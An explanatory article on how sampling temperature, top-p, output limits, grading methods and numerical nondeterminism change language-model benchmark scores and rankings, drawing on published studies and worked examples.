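# How decoding temperature and answer length affect benchmark accuracy and model rankings

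## How does a model's text become a benchmark score?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a method for marking the answers. AI developers and outside testers use benchmarks to measure what language models can do, and they publish the results as percentages and ranked tables. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model computes probabilities for the next token, other software turns those probabilities into text, and a grading procedure marks the text. Choices about how to generate the text and how to grade it can change the score even when the model stays the same.

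A benchmark puts each question in a prompt. The model scores possible next tokens, converts the scores to probabilities and uses them to generate text. The benchmark then marks the final answer in that text, averages the marks across questions and ranks models by comparing their averages. A short arithmetic question can illustrate these steps: "A box holds 12 pencils. Maya buys 4 boxes and gives away 9 pencils. How many does she have left?" The correct answer is 39.

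### From the question to token probabilities

The evaluator first wraps the question in a prompt template, which is fixed text with instructions. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard*, a guide from a research group that runs benchmarks itself, compares the templates that four software packages use for GPQA-Diamond. This benchmark has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. One template ends with "Let's think step by step", which encourages a longer answer, while another requests only the letter of the right option. The default temperature is 0 in one package (for models reached over the internet), 0.5 in two and 1.0 in the fourth.

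Given the prompt, the model calculates a number for every token in its vocabulary. Researchers call these numbers logits; "token scores" is a plainer name. A standard function, the softmax, converts them into probabilities that add up to 1, and temperature (T) enters as the number that divides every token score first. In the notation of Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, where y_i is the score of token i, the formula reads:

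probability of token i = exp(y_i / T) / Σ_j exp(y_j / T)

The sum in the denominator runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. Suppose the model has written "4 × 12 = 48 and 48 − 9 =" and only three tokens have a real chance of coming next: "39" with a score of 2, "41" with a score of 1 and "37" with a score of 0. At T = 1, the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so "39" has a probability of 7.39/11.11, or 66.5%. Dividing by T = 0.5 doubles the scores to 4, 2 and 0. The exponentials become 54.60, 7.39 and 1, and the probability of "39" rises to 86.7%.

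| Next token | Score | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 2 | 66.5% | 86.7% | 99.995% |
| 41 | 1 | 24.5% | 11.7% | 0.005% |
| 37 | 0 | 9.0% | 1.6% | about 0.0000002% |

The tokens rank in the same order in every column because temperature changes the ratios between their probabilities but not their order. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities is exp((y_i − y_j)/T), which for "39" against "41" is 2.7 at T = 1 and about 22,000 at T = 0.1. The formula is undefined at T = 0 because it would divide by zero, so software treats a request for temperature zero as an instruction to take the most likely token every time.

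### From probabilities to text

Greedy decoding always takes the most likely next token, which here would give "39". It considers only one token at a time, and Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, that it can miss a likely continuation that starts with a less likely token. The usual alternative is sampling, which draws each token at random according to its probability. At T = 1, sampling would put "41" after the equals sign about one time in four.

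Most evaluators who sample also trim the list of candidate tokens. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced the most common method, top-p or nucleus sampling, to deal with the tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together come up too often. Top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the rest and rescales what remains. With p = 0.9 and T = 1, "39" and "41" together reach 91%, so "37" is dropped and the other two rescale to 73% and 27%. With p = 0.95 all three stay in, so a temperature reported without its top-p doesn't fully describe the sampling. The two settings also interact if the software applies temperature first, as is common. At T = 0.5 the top two tokens already hold 98% between them, so "37" is dropped even at p = 0.95.

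The software appends each chosen token to the text, and the model computes new scores for the next position. One draw can therefore affect the rest of the answer. If "41" is drawn, every later token depends on a text that contains "41". The effect of temperature also depends on answer length, because a longer answer has more draws that could produce an unlikely token. If each draw has a 1-in-1,000 chance of producing an odd token from the tail, the chance of at least one is 18% over 200 tokens and 86% over 2,000. These figures do not estimate the error rate, because many odd tokens are harmless and a model may correct a mistake later in the answer.

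Generation stops when the model produces a special end token or when the text reaches the output limit, the maximum number of tokens that the evaluator or the provider allows, so a longer answer is cut off. Limits vary widely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) allowed reasoning models 32,768 tokens and other models 2,048.

A reasoning model works a problem out at length before answering. The text of that working consists of reasoning tokens, which some providers show to the user and others hide. The final answer comes afterwards, and most benchmarks score only that. For the pencil question, the reasoning might include the multiplication, the subtraction, a doubt about whether the boxes were full and a second subtraction as a check, while the final answer is "39". Reasoning tokens use computation and space even when they are hidden, and Artificial Analysis' *Language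 Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* counts them as output tokens whether or not the provider returns their text. A model that uses its whole token allowance on reasoning produces no final answer.

Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, publishes its rules for these settings in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* (version 5.0.1, November 2026). It runs models without a reasoning stage at temperature 0 and reasoning models at 0.6, unless the developer recommends another value. It limits output to 16,384 tokens for models without a reasoning stage and gives reasoning models the highest limit their developers permit. Two models in the same ranking may therefore have answered at different temperatures and under different output limits. This is defensible because developers tune their models for particular settings, but it means the ranking compares each model together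 with its settings.

### From text to a mark

Evaluators mark answers in four main ways, and length has a different way into each.

**Exact match after an extraction rule** uses a fixed text pattern to find the final answer in the output, then compares that answer with the answer key. For multiple-choice questions, Artificial Analysis looks first for the word "Answer" followed by a colon and a letter. If that fails, the program tries eight looser patterns in order, such as a letter inside a LaTeX box or a lone letter at the end. It always takes the last match, because a model may correct itself. The method takes little compute and anyone can rerun it, but the pattern does not account for meaning. If the model answers "39" and then adds "check: 39 + 9 = 48, which fills 4 boxes", a rule that takes the last number in the text will return 4 and mark a correct answer wrong. Programming benchmarks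 use a related method. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) counted a program as correct if it passed a set of prepared tests.

A **reference grader** is a second language model that receives the question, the known correct answer and the output, and decides whether the output's answer matches the correct one. It would accept "Thirty-nine pencils" if the correct answer is 39, where a strict pattern might reject it. Artificial Analysis uses this method to mark HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 difficult questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. Its instructions to the grader are to extract the final answer, record "None" if there isn't one, allow a small margin on numbers and not attempt the problem itself. The grader has to find the answer before it can compare it, which is harder in a long, rambling output than in a line or two.

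Many tasks, such as writing a report, have no single correct answer. For these, a **preference judge**, which can be a model or a person, compares two answers to the same task and decides which is better. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes versions that force a choice, that allow a tie, or that separate "both good" from "both bad". Given two correct solutions to the pencil problem, the judge would have to choose on clarity or completeness, and such judges may favour the longer answer. Evaluators usually convert the wins and losses into Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

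**A rubric** is a list of criteria, each worth points. For the pencil question, it might give one point each for the multiplication, the subtraction and stating the result in pencils. HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations, uses rubrics written by physicians. A judge model checks each criterion separately, and the score is the points earned divided by the total of positive points, with deductions for criteria that describe faults. A longer reply has more chances to meet criteria, but also more chances to contain faults. The score also depends on how the results for each criterion are combined. For the GDP.pdf benchmark, Artificial Analysis reports the share of attempts that pass every criterion as its headline figure and the average share of criteria passed as a second figure. An attempt that meets 12 of 13 criteria counts as 0% in the headline figure and 92% in the second.

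### From marks to a score and a rank

The mark a model gets for one sampled answer depends partly on luck. A steadier quantity is the success probability, the chance that the model answers a given question correctly under stated decoding settings. If the only uncertain step in the pencil question is the token after the last equals sign, and a wrong token there makes the answer wrong, the success probability is 66.5% at T = 1 and 86.7% at T = 0.5.

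Lower temperature helped because the correct token had the highest score, so greedy decoding turned a two-in-three chance of success into a certainty. If the scores of "39" and "41" were exchanged, the success probability would be 24.5% at T = 1, 11.7% at T = 0.5 and zero under greedy decoding. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) treat each question's success probability as a function of temperature and note that at T = 0, with every other source of randomness removed, it can only be 0 or 1.

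One complete pass of a model through a benchmark is a run. The share of questions that the model answers correctly with one attempt each is pass@1, and evaluators often average it over several runs. The name comes from a family of measures, pass@k, which count a question as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. Chen and colleagues estimate pass@k by generating n answers to each question, counting the c correct ones, and averaging this expression over the questions, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a:

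1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

For k = 1, the fraction is (n − c)/n, so the expression simplifies to c/n, the share of answers that are correct. *QuestA* (2025), a paper on training reasoning models, uses a typical setup, usually sampling 32 answers per question at T = 0.7 and top-p 0.95, with at most 32,768 tokens each. Sampling more answers brings the average closer to the true success probability at the temperature used, but doesn't show what that probability would be at any other temperature.

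An average score can hide large differences in success rate between questions. Chen and colleagues show three programming problems that their 12-billion-parameter model solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Pass@1 over those three would be about 36%, though none of the individual probabilities is close to that figure. Greedy decoding replaces each probability with a 0 or a 1, so the new average may not be close to the old one.

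The last step is to sort models by score, or by a weighted average of scores on several benchmarks. Miller (2024) observes in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that a score usually means little except in comparison with other models' scores. If model A leads model B by g points, and a new setting changes A's score by a points and B's by b points, B overtakes A when b − a is greater than g. A small effect can therefore reorder two models with close scores if it differs between them, while a shift of any size that is equal for all models leaves the ranking unchanged.

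An example from Miller shows how temperature can affect models' scores unevenly. A model answers true-or-false questions with a single token, and at T = 1 its success probabilities are spread evenly between one third and 1, so its expected score is 66.7%. Greedy decoding raises every probability above one half to 1 and lowers the rest to 0. Three quarters of the questions have probabilities above one half, so the score rises to 75%. We can compare this model with a second hypothetical one that, at any temperature, is always right on 70% of the questions and always wrong on the others. With both models unchanged, the second leads by 3.3 points at T = 1 but trails by 5 points under greedy decoding.

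Chance can do the same when the gap is small. In another of Miller's invented comparisons, two models score 83.6% and 86.7% on a programming benchmark with 164 problems, a difference of about five problems. The 95% confidence interval for this difference accounts for chance in both the choice of problems and the models' answers. It runs from a 7.2-point deficit for the lower-scoring model to a 1.0-point lead.

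## How much does temperature change accuracy, and when does it reorder models?

Temperature can change which of two models ranks higher because greedy and sampled scores measure different things. Greedy decoding counts a question as correct whenever the model's preferred path leads to the right answer, even if the preference is slight. A sampled score is the average probability of a correct answer, so it also depends on how strong the preference is. One model can therefore score higher with greedy decoding while the other scores higher with sampling.

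### Two models that change places

Temperature can reverse the ranking of two models, as in a hypothetical benchmark of two-option questions with one-token answers. At T = 1, model A gives the right option a probability of 0.6 on every question. Model B gives it 0.95 on 70% of the questions and 0.05 on the other 30%. Under greedy decoding, A always picks the right option and scores 100%, while B scores 70%. If both models sample at T = 1, A's expected score is 60% and B's is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 68%.

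With only two options, the softmax formula reduces to a short expression for the temperatures in between. If p is the probability of the right option at T = 1, its probability at temperature T is:

p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so A scores 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) = 69.2%.

| Temperature | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 70.0% | A |
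| 0.2 | 88.4% | 70.0% | A |
| 0.45 | 71.1% | 69.9% | A |
| 0.5 | 69.2% | 69.9% | B |
| 0.7 | 64.1% | 69.4% | B |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 68.0% | B |

The ranking of A and B flips between T = 0.45 and T = 0.5. B's accuracy hardly changes because its probabilities are already close to 0 or 1, while A's weak preference for the right option grows quickly as the temperature falls. Both rankings are accurate. A is the better choice for someone who uses greedy decoding, or who asks many times and keeps the most common answer, while B is better for someone who samples once at T = 1.

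A lower temperature would have reduced A's accuracy if A had weakly preferred the wrong answer, as it would if the two scores in the pencil question were swapped. Real benchmarks contain both kinds of question, so gains on some partly cancel losses on others.

Orly and colleagues ran four open models, the largest with 20 billion parameters, on programming, mathematics and questions about what people in a story believe. For each question, they typically drew 1,500 answers at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. For nearly every question, the probability of a correct answer either started at 1 at temperature zero and fell as the temperature rose, or started at 0, climbed to a single peak and then fell. Many easy questions peaked at a temperature very close to zero, so greedy decoding got them wrong but a little randomness was enough to get them right. A near-tie between two tokens can produce this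 pattern. If the wrong token's score is higher by 0.01, greedy decoding always picks it, but sampling at T = 0.1 picks the right token 47.5% of the time.

### Why long answers are more sensitive

Temperature can affect accuracy more in longer answers because they have more points where sampling can go wrong. Suppose a program has 50 points where the right continuation has a probability of 0.99 at T = 1, there is only one wrong alternative, and a single wrong choice ruins the program. The chance of getting all 50 right is then 0.99^50, or 60.5%. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 cuts the chance of a wrong choice at each point from 1% to 0.14%, which raises the chance of a working program to 93.2%, a gain of about 33 percentage points. With only one such point, the same change would raise the chance of success from 99.0% to 99.9%.

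This arithmetic assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one, so the true loss should often be smaller. Recovery is harder in code than in an essay, since one wrong symbol can make a program fail its tests.

At very low temperature, models that reason at length can also get stuck repeating themselves. Under greedy decoding, the text so far determines the next token, apart from small numerical differences. Once a passage starts to repeat, the same continuation becomes even more likely, and no random draw breaks the pattern. The model can keep rechecking the same step until it reaches the output limit without giving a final answer.

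*Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) has figures for this in an unusually fragile case, the open model Qwen3-32B squeezed down to 2 bits per weight:

| Setting | Correct | Answers with loops | Answers that hit the output limit | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 60.6% | 28.8% | 26.2% | 10,248 |
| T = 0.6 | 65.0% | 18.0% | 13.2% | 7,325 |

Sampling halved the number of answers that hit the length limit but raised accuracy by only 4.4 points. Either many of the newly finished answers were still wrong, or sampling got some questions wrong that greedy decoding had got right. The smaller Qwen3-8B, compressed in the same way, scored 16–17% under both settings and looped or hit the limit almost every time, which suggests that sampling helps only models with a less severe problem. The problem isn't confined to compressed models. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide*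 lists looping and worse performance on complex mathematics and reasoning as possible results of setting the temperature below 1.0.

### Multiple-choice and recall questions

*The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Renze and Guven, 2024) is the best-known evidence that temperature doesn't matter. Renze and Guven built multiple-choice exams from ten existing problem sets in science, law, medicine, mathematics and other subjects. They tested nine models from 2023 and early 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on a 100-question exam at eleven temperatures from 0 to 1, with ten attempts at each question. They also tested GPT-3.5 on a 1,000-question version. The models wrote out their reasoning before choosing an option.

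None of the nine models showed a statistically significant change in accuracy, though most declined slightly as the temperature rose. For GPT-3.5 on the large exam, the p-value was 0.403, meaning that differences at least this big would occur about 40% of the time if temperature had no effect.

Renze and Guven used the Kruskal–Wallis test, which was a weak choice for detecting small effects of temperature. It treats the results at different temperatures as independent groups, but every group contained the same questions, so the large differences in difficulty between questions hide small effects. Several of the p-values are 0.99 or higher, as one would expect from this mismatch. A test that compared each question with itself at another temperature would have had a better chance of finding a small change. The results make a large effect on these exams unlikely, but they can't show that the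 effect is zero.

Two of the ten subjects were exceptions for GPT-3.5: analytical reasoning from the American law school admission test (p < 0.001) and mathematics from the SAT (p = 0.019). In both, the model's results on individual problems were all or nothing at T = 0 and more mixed from 0.1 upwards, but the average barely changed because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others, as described above.

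Later tests with better designs or newer models mostly agree. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared T = 0 with T = 1 for four recent open models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma-4-31B, on 1,094 questions about little-known facts. It kept all other settings fixed and used a statistical test that paired each question's results at the two temperatures. The share of questions with complete recall changed by at most 0.46 percentage points, no change was statistically significant, and the ranking stayed the same.

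Kang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *QuantEval*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 on quantitative finance at temperatures of 0, 0.3 and 0.7. Accuracy changed by at most 0.6 points on 660 knowledge questions and 0.8 points on 855 calculation questions. On 60 coding tasks, the share of trading strategies that ran without failing changed by at most 1.7 points, or one task. The coding figures need some caution because GPT-5's rate at T = 0 is 53.3% in the temperature test but 51.7% in the main results, which Kang and colleagues also describe as produced at T = 0. This unexplained difference is also one task, as large as the biggest change across temperatures.

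*EpiQAL* (2026), an epidemiology benchmark, tested twelve models at T = 0 and T = 0.3 without written-out reasoning. The average change per model was under one point on each of its three parts. The correlation between the rankings at the two temperatures was at least 0.993, where 1 means identical order. *EpiQAL* concludes that temperature does not affect the ranking, but two neighbouring models did swap places on the first part, which is enough to lower the correlation to 0.993 when there are twelve models. Qwen3-30B-A3B trails GLM-4.5-Air by 87.8% to 88.0% at T = 0 and leads it by 88.2% to 87.4% at T = 0.3. These two models are effectively tied, so the swap means little, but a ranked table would still show it.

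### Code and written-out mathematics

The effect of temperature changes when a single mistake can spoil a long answer. In *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared greedy decoding with sampling at T = 1 and top-p 1, which excludes no token, however unlikely. They drew 128 answers per question on HumanEval (164 programming problems) and GSM8K (1,319 school mathematics problems), 32 on a multiple-choice test, and 16 on benchmarks of open requests, including Arena-Hard, where a preference judge compares answers to 500 mostly technical requests with those of a baseline model.

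| Model | HumanEval: greedy | HumanEval: sampled | GSM8K: greedy | GSM8K: sampled | Arena-Hard: greedy | Arena-Hard: sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 89.6 | 84.1 | 84.5 | 83.8 | 80.1 | 75.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 67.7 | 48.2 | 83.5 | 72.0 | 23.7 | 16.1 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 64.6 | 49.3 | 85.4 | 81.7 | 42.8 | 40.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 58.5 | 31.8 | 67.6 | 64.4 | 23.5 | 18.4 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 55.5 | 36.4 | 82.9 | 81.0 | 32.8 | 27.0 |
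| Yi-1.5-6B | 48.2 | 35.7 | 74.5 | 73.1 | 13.7 | 11.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8 | 25.9 | 45.9 | 42.0 | 12.5 | 12.6 |

Every model scored lower on HumanEval with sampling than with greedy decoding, by between 5.5 points for GPT-4-Turbo and 26.7 for Llama-3-8B. Song and colleagues point out a reversal on Arena-Hard, where Qwen2-7B leads Llama-3-8B by 23.7 to 23.5 under greedy decoding, but Llama-3-8B leads by 18.4 to 16.1 when both sample. The greedy lead amounts to about one request in 500, so the change is better described as a tie becoming a clear gap. The sampled scores are averages over 16 runs, and the 2.3-point difference is about eight times the remaining uncertainty from random sampling.

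The same results include stronger reversals. On HumanEval, Llama-3-8B beats Yi-1.5-6B by 10.3 points under greedy decoding but loses to it by 3.9 points when both use sampling. On GSM8K, sampling lowers Qwen2-7B's score by 11.5 points and Yi-1.5-6B's by only 1.4, which turns a 9-point lead for Qwen2-7B into a 1.1-point deficit. The rankings reversed despite these large gaps because one model in each pair was much less consistent than the other at reproducing its right answers under sampling.

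With sampling, the smallest models lost the largest share of their GSM8K scores. Qwen2 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters kept 45%, 58% and 86% of their greedy scores. On the multiple-choice test, sampling changed the scores of the seven models in the table by less than 3 points. On AlpacaEval, a set of simpler open-ended requests, six of the seven scored slightly higher with sampling.

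Song and colleagues also give an example of how poorly one greedy answer can represent a model. A boy has paid $60 for ten karate classes, and his parents won't sign him up again if the cost per class he attends exceeds $10. The model must work out how many classes he can miss. The answer is four, because $60 pays for six classes at $10 each. Qwen2-7B's greedy answer was 4, so greedy decoding scored 100% on this question, even though 89% of the model's 128 sampled answers were wrong. The greedy answer was right only by luck, because the model calculated a price of $6 per class and then subtracted 6 dollars from 10 classes.

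### Reasoning models

Results for reasoning models suggest the opposite. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models with about 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, trained to reason at length about mathematics. The benchmarks were two math competitions, AIME'24 (30 questions) and AMC'23 (40 questions), and MATH500 (500 questions). The study allowed up to 32,768 tokens per answer and averaged scores over ten runs for the competitions and three for MATH500.

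In the first experiment, temperature ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with top-p fixed at 0.9. Accuracy changed by up to 15 points. The best scores tended to come at higher temperatures, but results also varied more between runs at those settings. In the second experiment, top-p ranged from 0 to 1, with temperature fixed at 0.8. Accuracy changed by up to 8 points and generally rose with top-p, without becoming less stable.

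Part of those swings is probably chance. Single runs of such models on AIME'24 often have a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the average of ten runs has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Even if temperature had no effect, the averages at the eleven temperatures would span about 5 points. The largest swings are well above 5 points, but "up to 15 points" is the most extreme case among nine models and three benchmarks, so it shouldn't be taken as typical.

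*Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026), which covers both kinds of model, supports the contrast with Song and colleagues. It tested six models on mechanical engineering tasks at twelve temperatures between 0 and 1. The accuracy of the two Gemma 4 models hardly changed. The other models got worse as temperature rose when they answered without reasoning, while gpt-oss-20b, set to reason at medium length, got better. Loops are one likely explanation for the difference, and training is another. Google states that it optimised Gemini 3's reasoning for the default temperature, so a lower value takes the model away from the conditions it was trained for.

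*Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (April 2026) describes a peak in accuracy at moderate temperatures, but the peak is well within the margin of error. There were 49, 50, 50 and 46 correct answers out of 156 at T = 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, respectively. The advantage over greedy decoding (T = 0) is one answer, or about 0.6 percentage points, and the margin of error on each percentage is about 7 points either way.

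### When the order changes

Differences in task explain most of the disagreement between these studies. Temperature had little effect on accuracy when the final answer was a letter or a fact, even if the model reasoned before answering. It had large effects when the model wrote programs, as expected from the compounding arithmetic. Reasoning models produced the longest outputs, but raising the temperature often improved their accuracy, because they can correct themselves and some of them loop at low temperature.

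The measured effect also depends on the range of temperatures tested. *EpiQAL* stopped at 0.3 and Kang and colleagues at 0.7, while Song and colleagues sampled at T = 1 without trimming unlikely tokens. Above 1, the losses become severe. GPT-3.5's accuracy on Renze and Guven's exam fell to zero at about T = 1.6, by which point its text was incoherent. At T = 1.5, Llama-3-8B could barely solve GSM8K or HumanEval problems, though Song and colleagues found that it still handled open-ended requests fairly well.

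Newer models seem to be less sensitive to temperature, although the evidence is indirect. Temperature has little effect on a model whose success probabilities are close to 0 or 1, like model B in the example. Later stages of training may push models toward those extremes. When Song and colleagues tested versions of Llama-3-8B with extra training on human preferences, scores on several benchmarks varied less between samples. But the recent tests that found small effects also used larger models and mostly short final answers, so they don't show how much of the difference is due to the models being newer. None of them repeats the HumanEval comparison with current flagship models, and some of those models no longer allow it.

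An apparent reversal in ranking is weaker evidence when the benchmark is small. *PhysAI-Bench* (Ferrag, Debbah and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 models on multiple-choice decisions for autonomous drones, at temperatures of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Most models' accuracy changed little, but the leader changed. GPT-5.3 Chat came first at T = 0 with 62.97%, while Grok 4.5 led at the three higher temperatures with scores from 63.17% to 64.44%. These scores come from only 35 questions, each worth 2.9 percentage points, repeated with three prompts and three runs.

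Even that reversal may not be real. Ferrag and colleagues also give Grok 4.5 an average of 63.89% over all its combinations of prompt and temperature. That average and its scores at the other three temperatures imply a score of about 63.5% at T = 0, which would put it ahead of GPT-5.3 Chat there too. The two sets of figures can't both be right, unless they average over different runs.

Temperature usually changed the gap between two of the recent models by a point or two on multiple-choice and recall questions, enough to reorder models that were nearly tied. On code, the gap between two of the small open models from 2024 changed by almost 15 points in the most extreme case, enough to reverse what looked like a clear lead.

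### One temperature for all, or each model's own?

An evaluator ranking models must either run them all at one temperature or run each at the setting that suits it. Renze and Guven recommend T = 0 for problem-solving, arguing that it does not lower accuracy and makes results easier to reproduce. Using a common temperature also stops developers from gaining an advantage by tuning the settings and makes the method easy to describe. Cho, Han and Do (2026) took this approach in *MI-CXR*, which tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on reading series of chest X-rays.

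The same temperature can produce different amounts of randomness in different models, because temperature divides a model's token scores and those scores can be on different scales. If one model's scores are all twice as large as another's, it needs T = 2 to match the other's probabilities at T = 1. A common temperature can also put one model at a setting that its developer advises against. Google "strongly" recommends leaving Gemini 3 at 1.0, and Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* repeats the advice. The X-ray benchmark used T = 0, and Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 38.7% against 41.1% for GPT-5.2, a gap small enough that the temperature could have affected their ranking.

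Hochlehnert and colleagues advise evaluators to tune temperature and top-p separately for each model, then keep those values for every task. Their survey of published results found that, without an agreed rule, developers had used different settings on the same 30 AIME'24 questions: T = 0.6 with top-p 0.95 for the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, T = 0.7 with top-p 0.8 for OpenThinker-32B, T = 0.4 for LIMR and T = 0 for s1.1. Anyone comparing the published scores was therefore comparing these settings as well as the models.

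Tuning the prompt and temperature can inflate a model's score, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck. Ferrag and colleagues tried twelve combinations of prompt and temperature for each model on 35 questions, then ran the best one on 500 new questions. Grok 4.5 fell from 70.5% to 49.1%. Most of that drop must come from harder questions, since Grok averaged only 63.9% over all twelve combinations, but up to about 6.6 points could come from picking the highest score. Grok also fell from a tie for first place to third, behind GPT-5.3 Chat and GPT-5.2 Chat. Evaluators who tune these settings therefore need enough questions to tune on and a separate set for the final score.

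Developers' recommended temperatures avoid this problem because they are set before the test begins. They are also closer to what users get. But developers may have picked them for good benchmark scores, and outsiders can't easily tell whether they did. *GYROval* (2026) compared T = 0 with the recommended temperatures for eleven models and found no significant differences, which suggests that the choice is often harmless. However, the study measured which cultural values the models favour, so the result may not carry over to accuracy on long problems.

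A growing number of models do not let users control the temperature. *EpiQAL* left GPT-5-mini and two DeepSeek reasoning models out of its temperature test because their interfaces did not support deterministic decoding. Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports temperature, top-p or top-k (a limit on how many candidate tokens remain), according to the *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many developers' models. The guide says OpenRouter ignores any values that users send for these settings. A developer forum post, *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, cites Anthropic's April 2026 guide and reports instead that a request with a non-default value returns an error. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite also ignore these settings, and Google has told developers that future generations will reject requests that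 contain them.

If a model's interface ignores the temperature setting instead of returning an error, the evaluator gets a normal answer and may report a temperature that the model never used. A temperature test would then find almost no effect, however sensitive the model really is. In Ferrag and colleagues' results, Claude Fable 5, from the same developer as Claude Opus 4.7, had the steadiest accuracy across temperatures. It may be robust to temperature, or its interface may have ignored the setting, and the scores alone can't show which.

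A ranking can't use T = 0 for every model if it includes models whose temperature is fixed at another value. The evaluator can leave those models out, as *EpiQAL* did for its temperature test, or run every model at its developer's default. Models with an adjustable temperature can then be run again at a common low temperature to check whether their order changes. If two models swap places, the evaluator should publish the scores from both runs with their settings, because the order then depends on which settings people will use.

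## Does temperature zero make an evaluation repeatable?

Temperature zero usually does not make an evaluation repeatable. It removes the random draw, so the same token scores always lead to the same token, but the scores themselves can vary slightly each time a server processes the same prompt. Most of these differences have no effect. When two tokens are almost tied, however, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the model then continues from a different text.

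### Why identical requests diverge

Language models usually run in BF16, a 16-bit number format that saves memory and time but holds only two to three significant decimal digits. Each addition ends with a rounding step, so a total can depend on the order of the additions. Yuan and colleagues illustrate this with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The smallest BF16 number above 1 is about 1.0078, so any result between the two has to round to one or the other:

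- (0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 comes to 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078.
- (0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 starts with 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which rounds down to 1 again.

In FP32, a 32-bit format with about seven significant digits, both orders give the same total here, but the order can still change the last digit of other sums.

A model computes each token score through long chains of additions, and changing the order of those additions can change the score. Yuan and colleagues attribute such changes to the timing of parallel calculations on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most models. Horace He quotes this explanation in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, and argues that it misses the main cause. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one GPU gave exactly the same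 result each time.

According to the post, the batch size varies, which is the number of requests that a server processes together. To keep all of a GPU's cores busy, the software cuts long sums into parts, adds up each part and then combines the subtotals. Where it makes the cuts can depend on the batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the service. A user who sends the same prompt at a quiet moment and at a busy one can therefore get slightly different scores. Changing the type of GPU, the number of GPUs or the software version can also change the cuts.

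Yuan and colleagues report a near-tie in which greedy decoding chose different words in two runs, although the question and the text so far were the same. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The first pair of probabilities corresponds to a gap of 0.125 between the two token scores, which is the distance between neighbouring BF16 numbers in the range from 16 to 32. If the scores were in that range, a single rounding step turned a lead of about six percentage points into a tie. In the pencil question, the scores of "39" and "41" differ by 1, so an error of this size would not have changed the answer.

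Once two runs differ by a token, each continues from a different text. Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open model, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are true, so this first difference would not have lowered the model's score.

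Repeated runs have more chances to diverge when answers are longer, just as sampling has more chances to introduce an error. Two long reasoning traces therefore rarely match in full, while two short answers often do.

### How far the scores move

Atil and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, two Llama-3 models and Mixtral-8x7B on eight multiple-choice tasks of 100 to 282 questions each. They ran each model ten times on each task, at temperature zero with a fixed seed (the number that starts a random-number generator). On some tasks, accuracy differed by 5% to 15% between a model's best and worst run. None of the five models gave repeatable accuracy on every task.

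Their summary also reports a gap of up to 70% between the best and worst possible performance, which are scores that combine answers from different runs. The best possible score counts a question as correct if any of the ten runs got it right, and the worst possible score counts it as wrong if any run got it wrong. For Mixtral on college mathematics, these scores are 75% and 3%, but the gap between actual runs was far smaller.

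The wording of an answer changed much more often than the chosen option. On a navigation task, GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs for 99.6% of the questions but wrote identical text for only 46%. Across models and tasks, longer outputs correlated with less agreement between runs. Atil and colleagues suggest that users could limit output length to make results more stable, but a correlation is weak evidence that this would work, because difficult questions may cause both long answers and unstable ones. A tight limit can also cut an answer off before the model reaches its conclusion.

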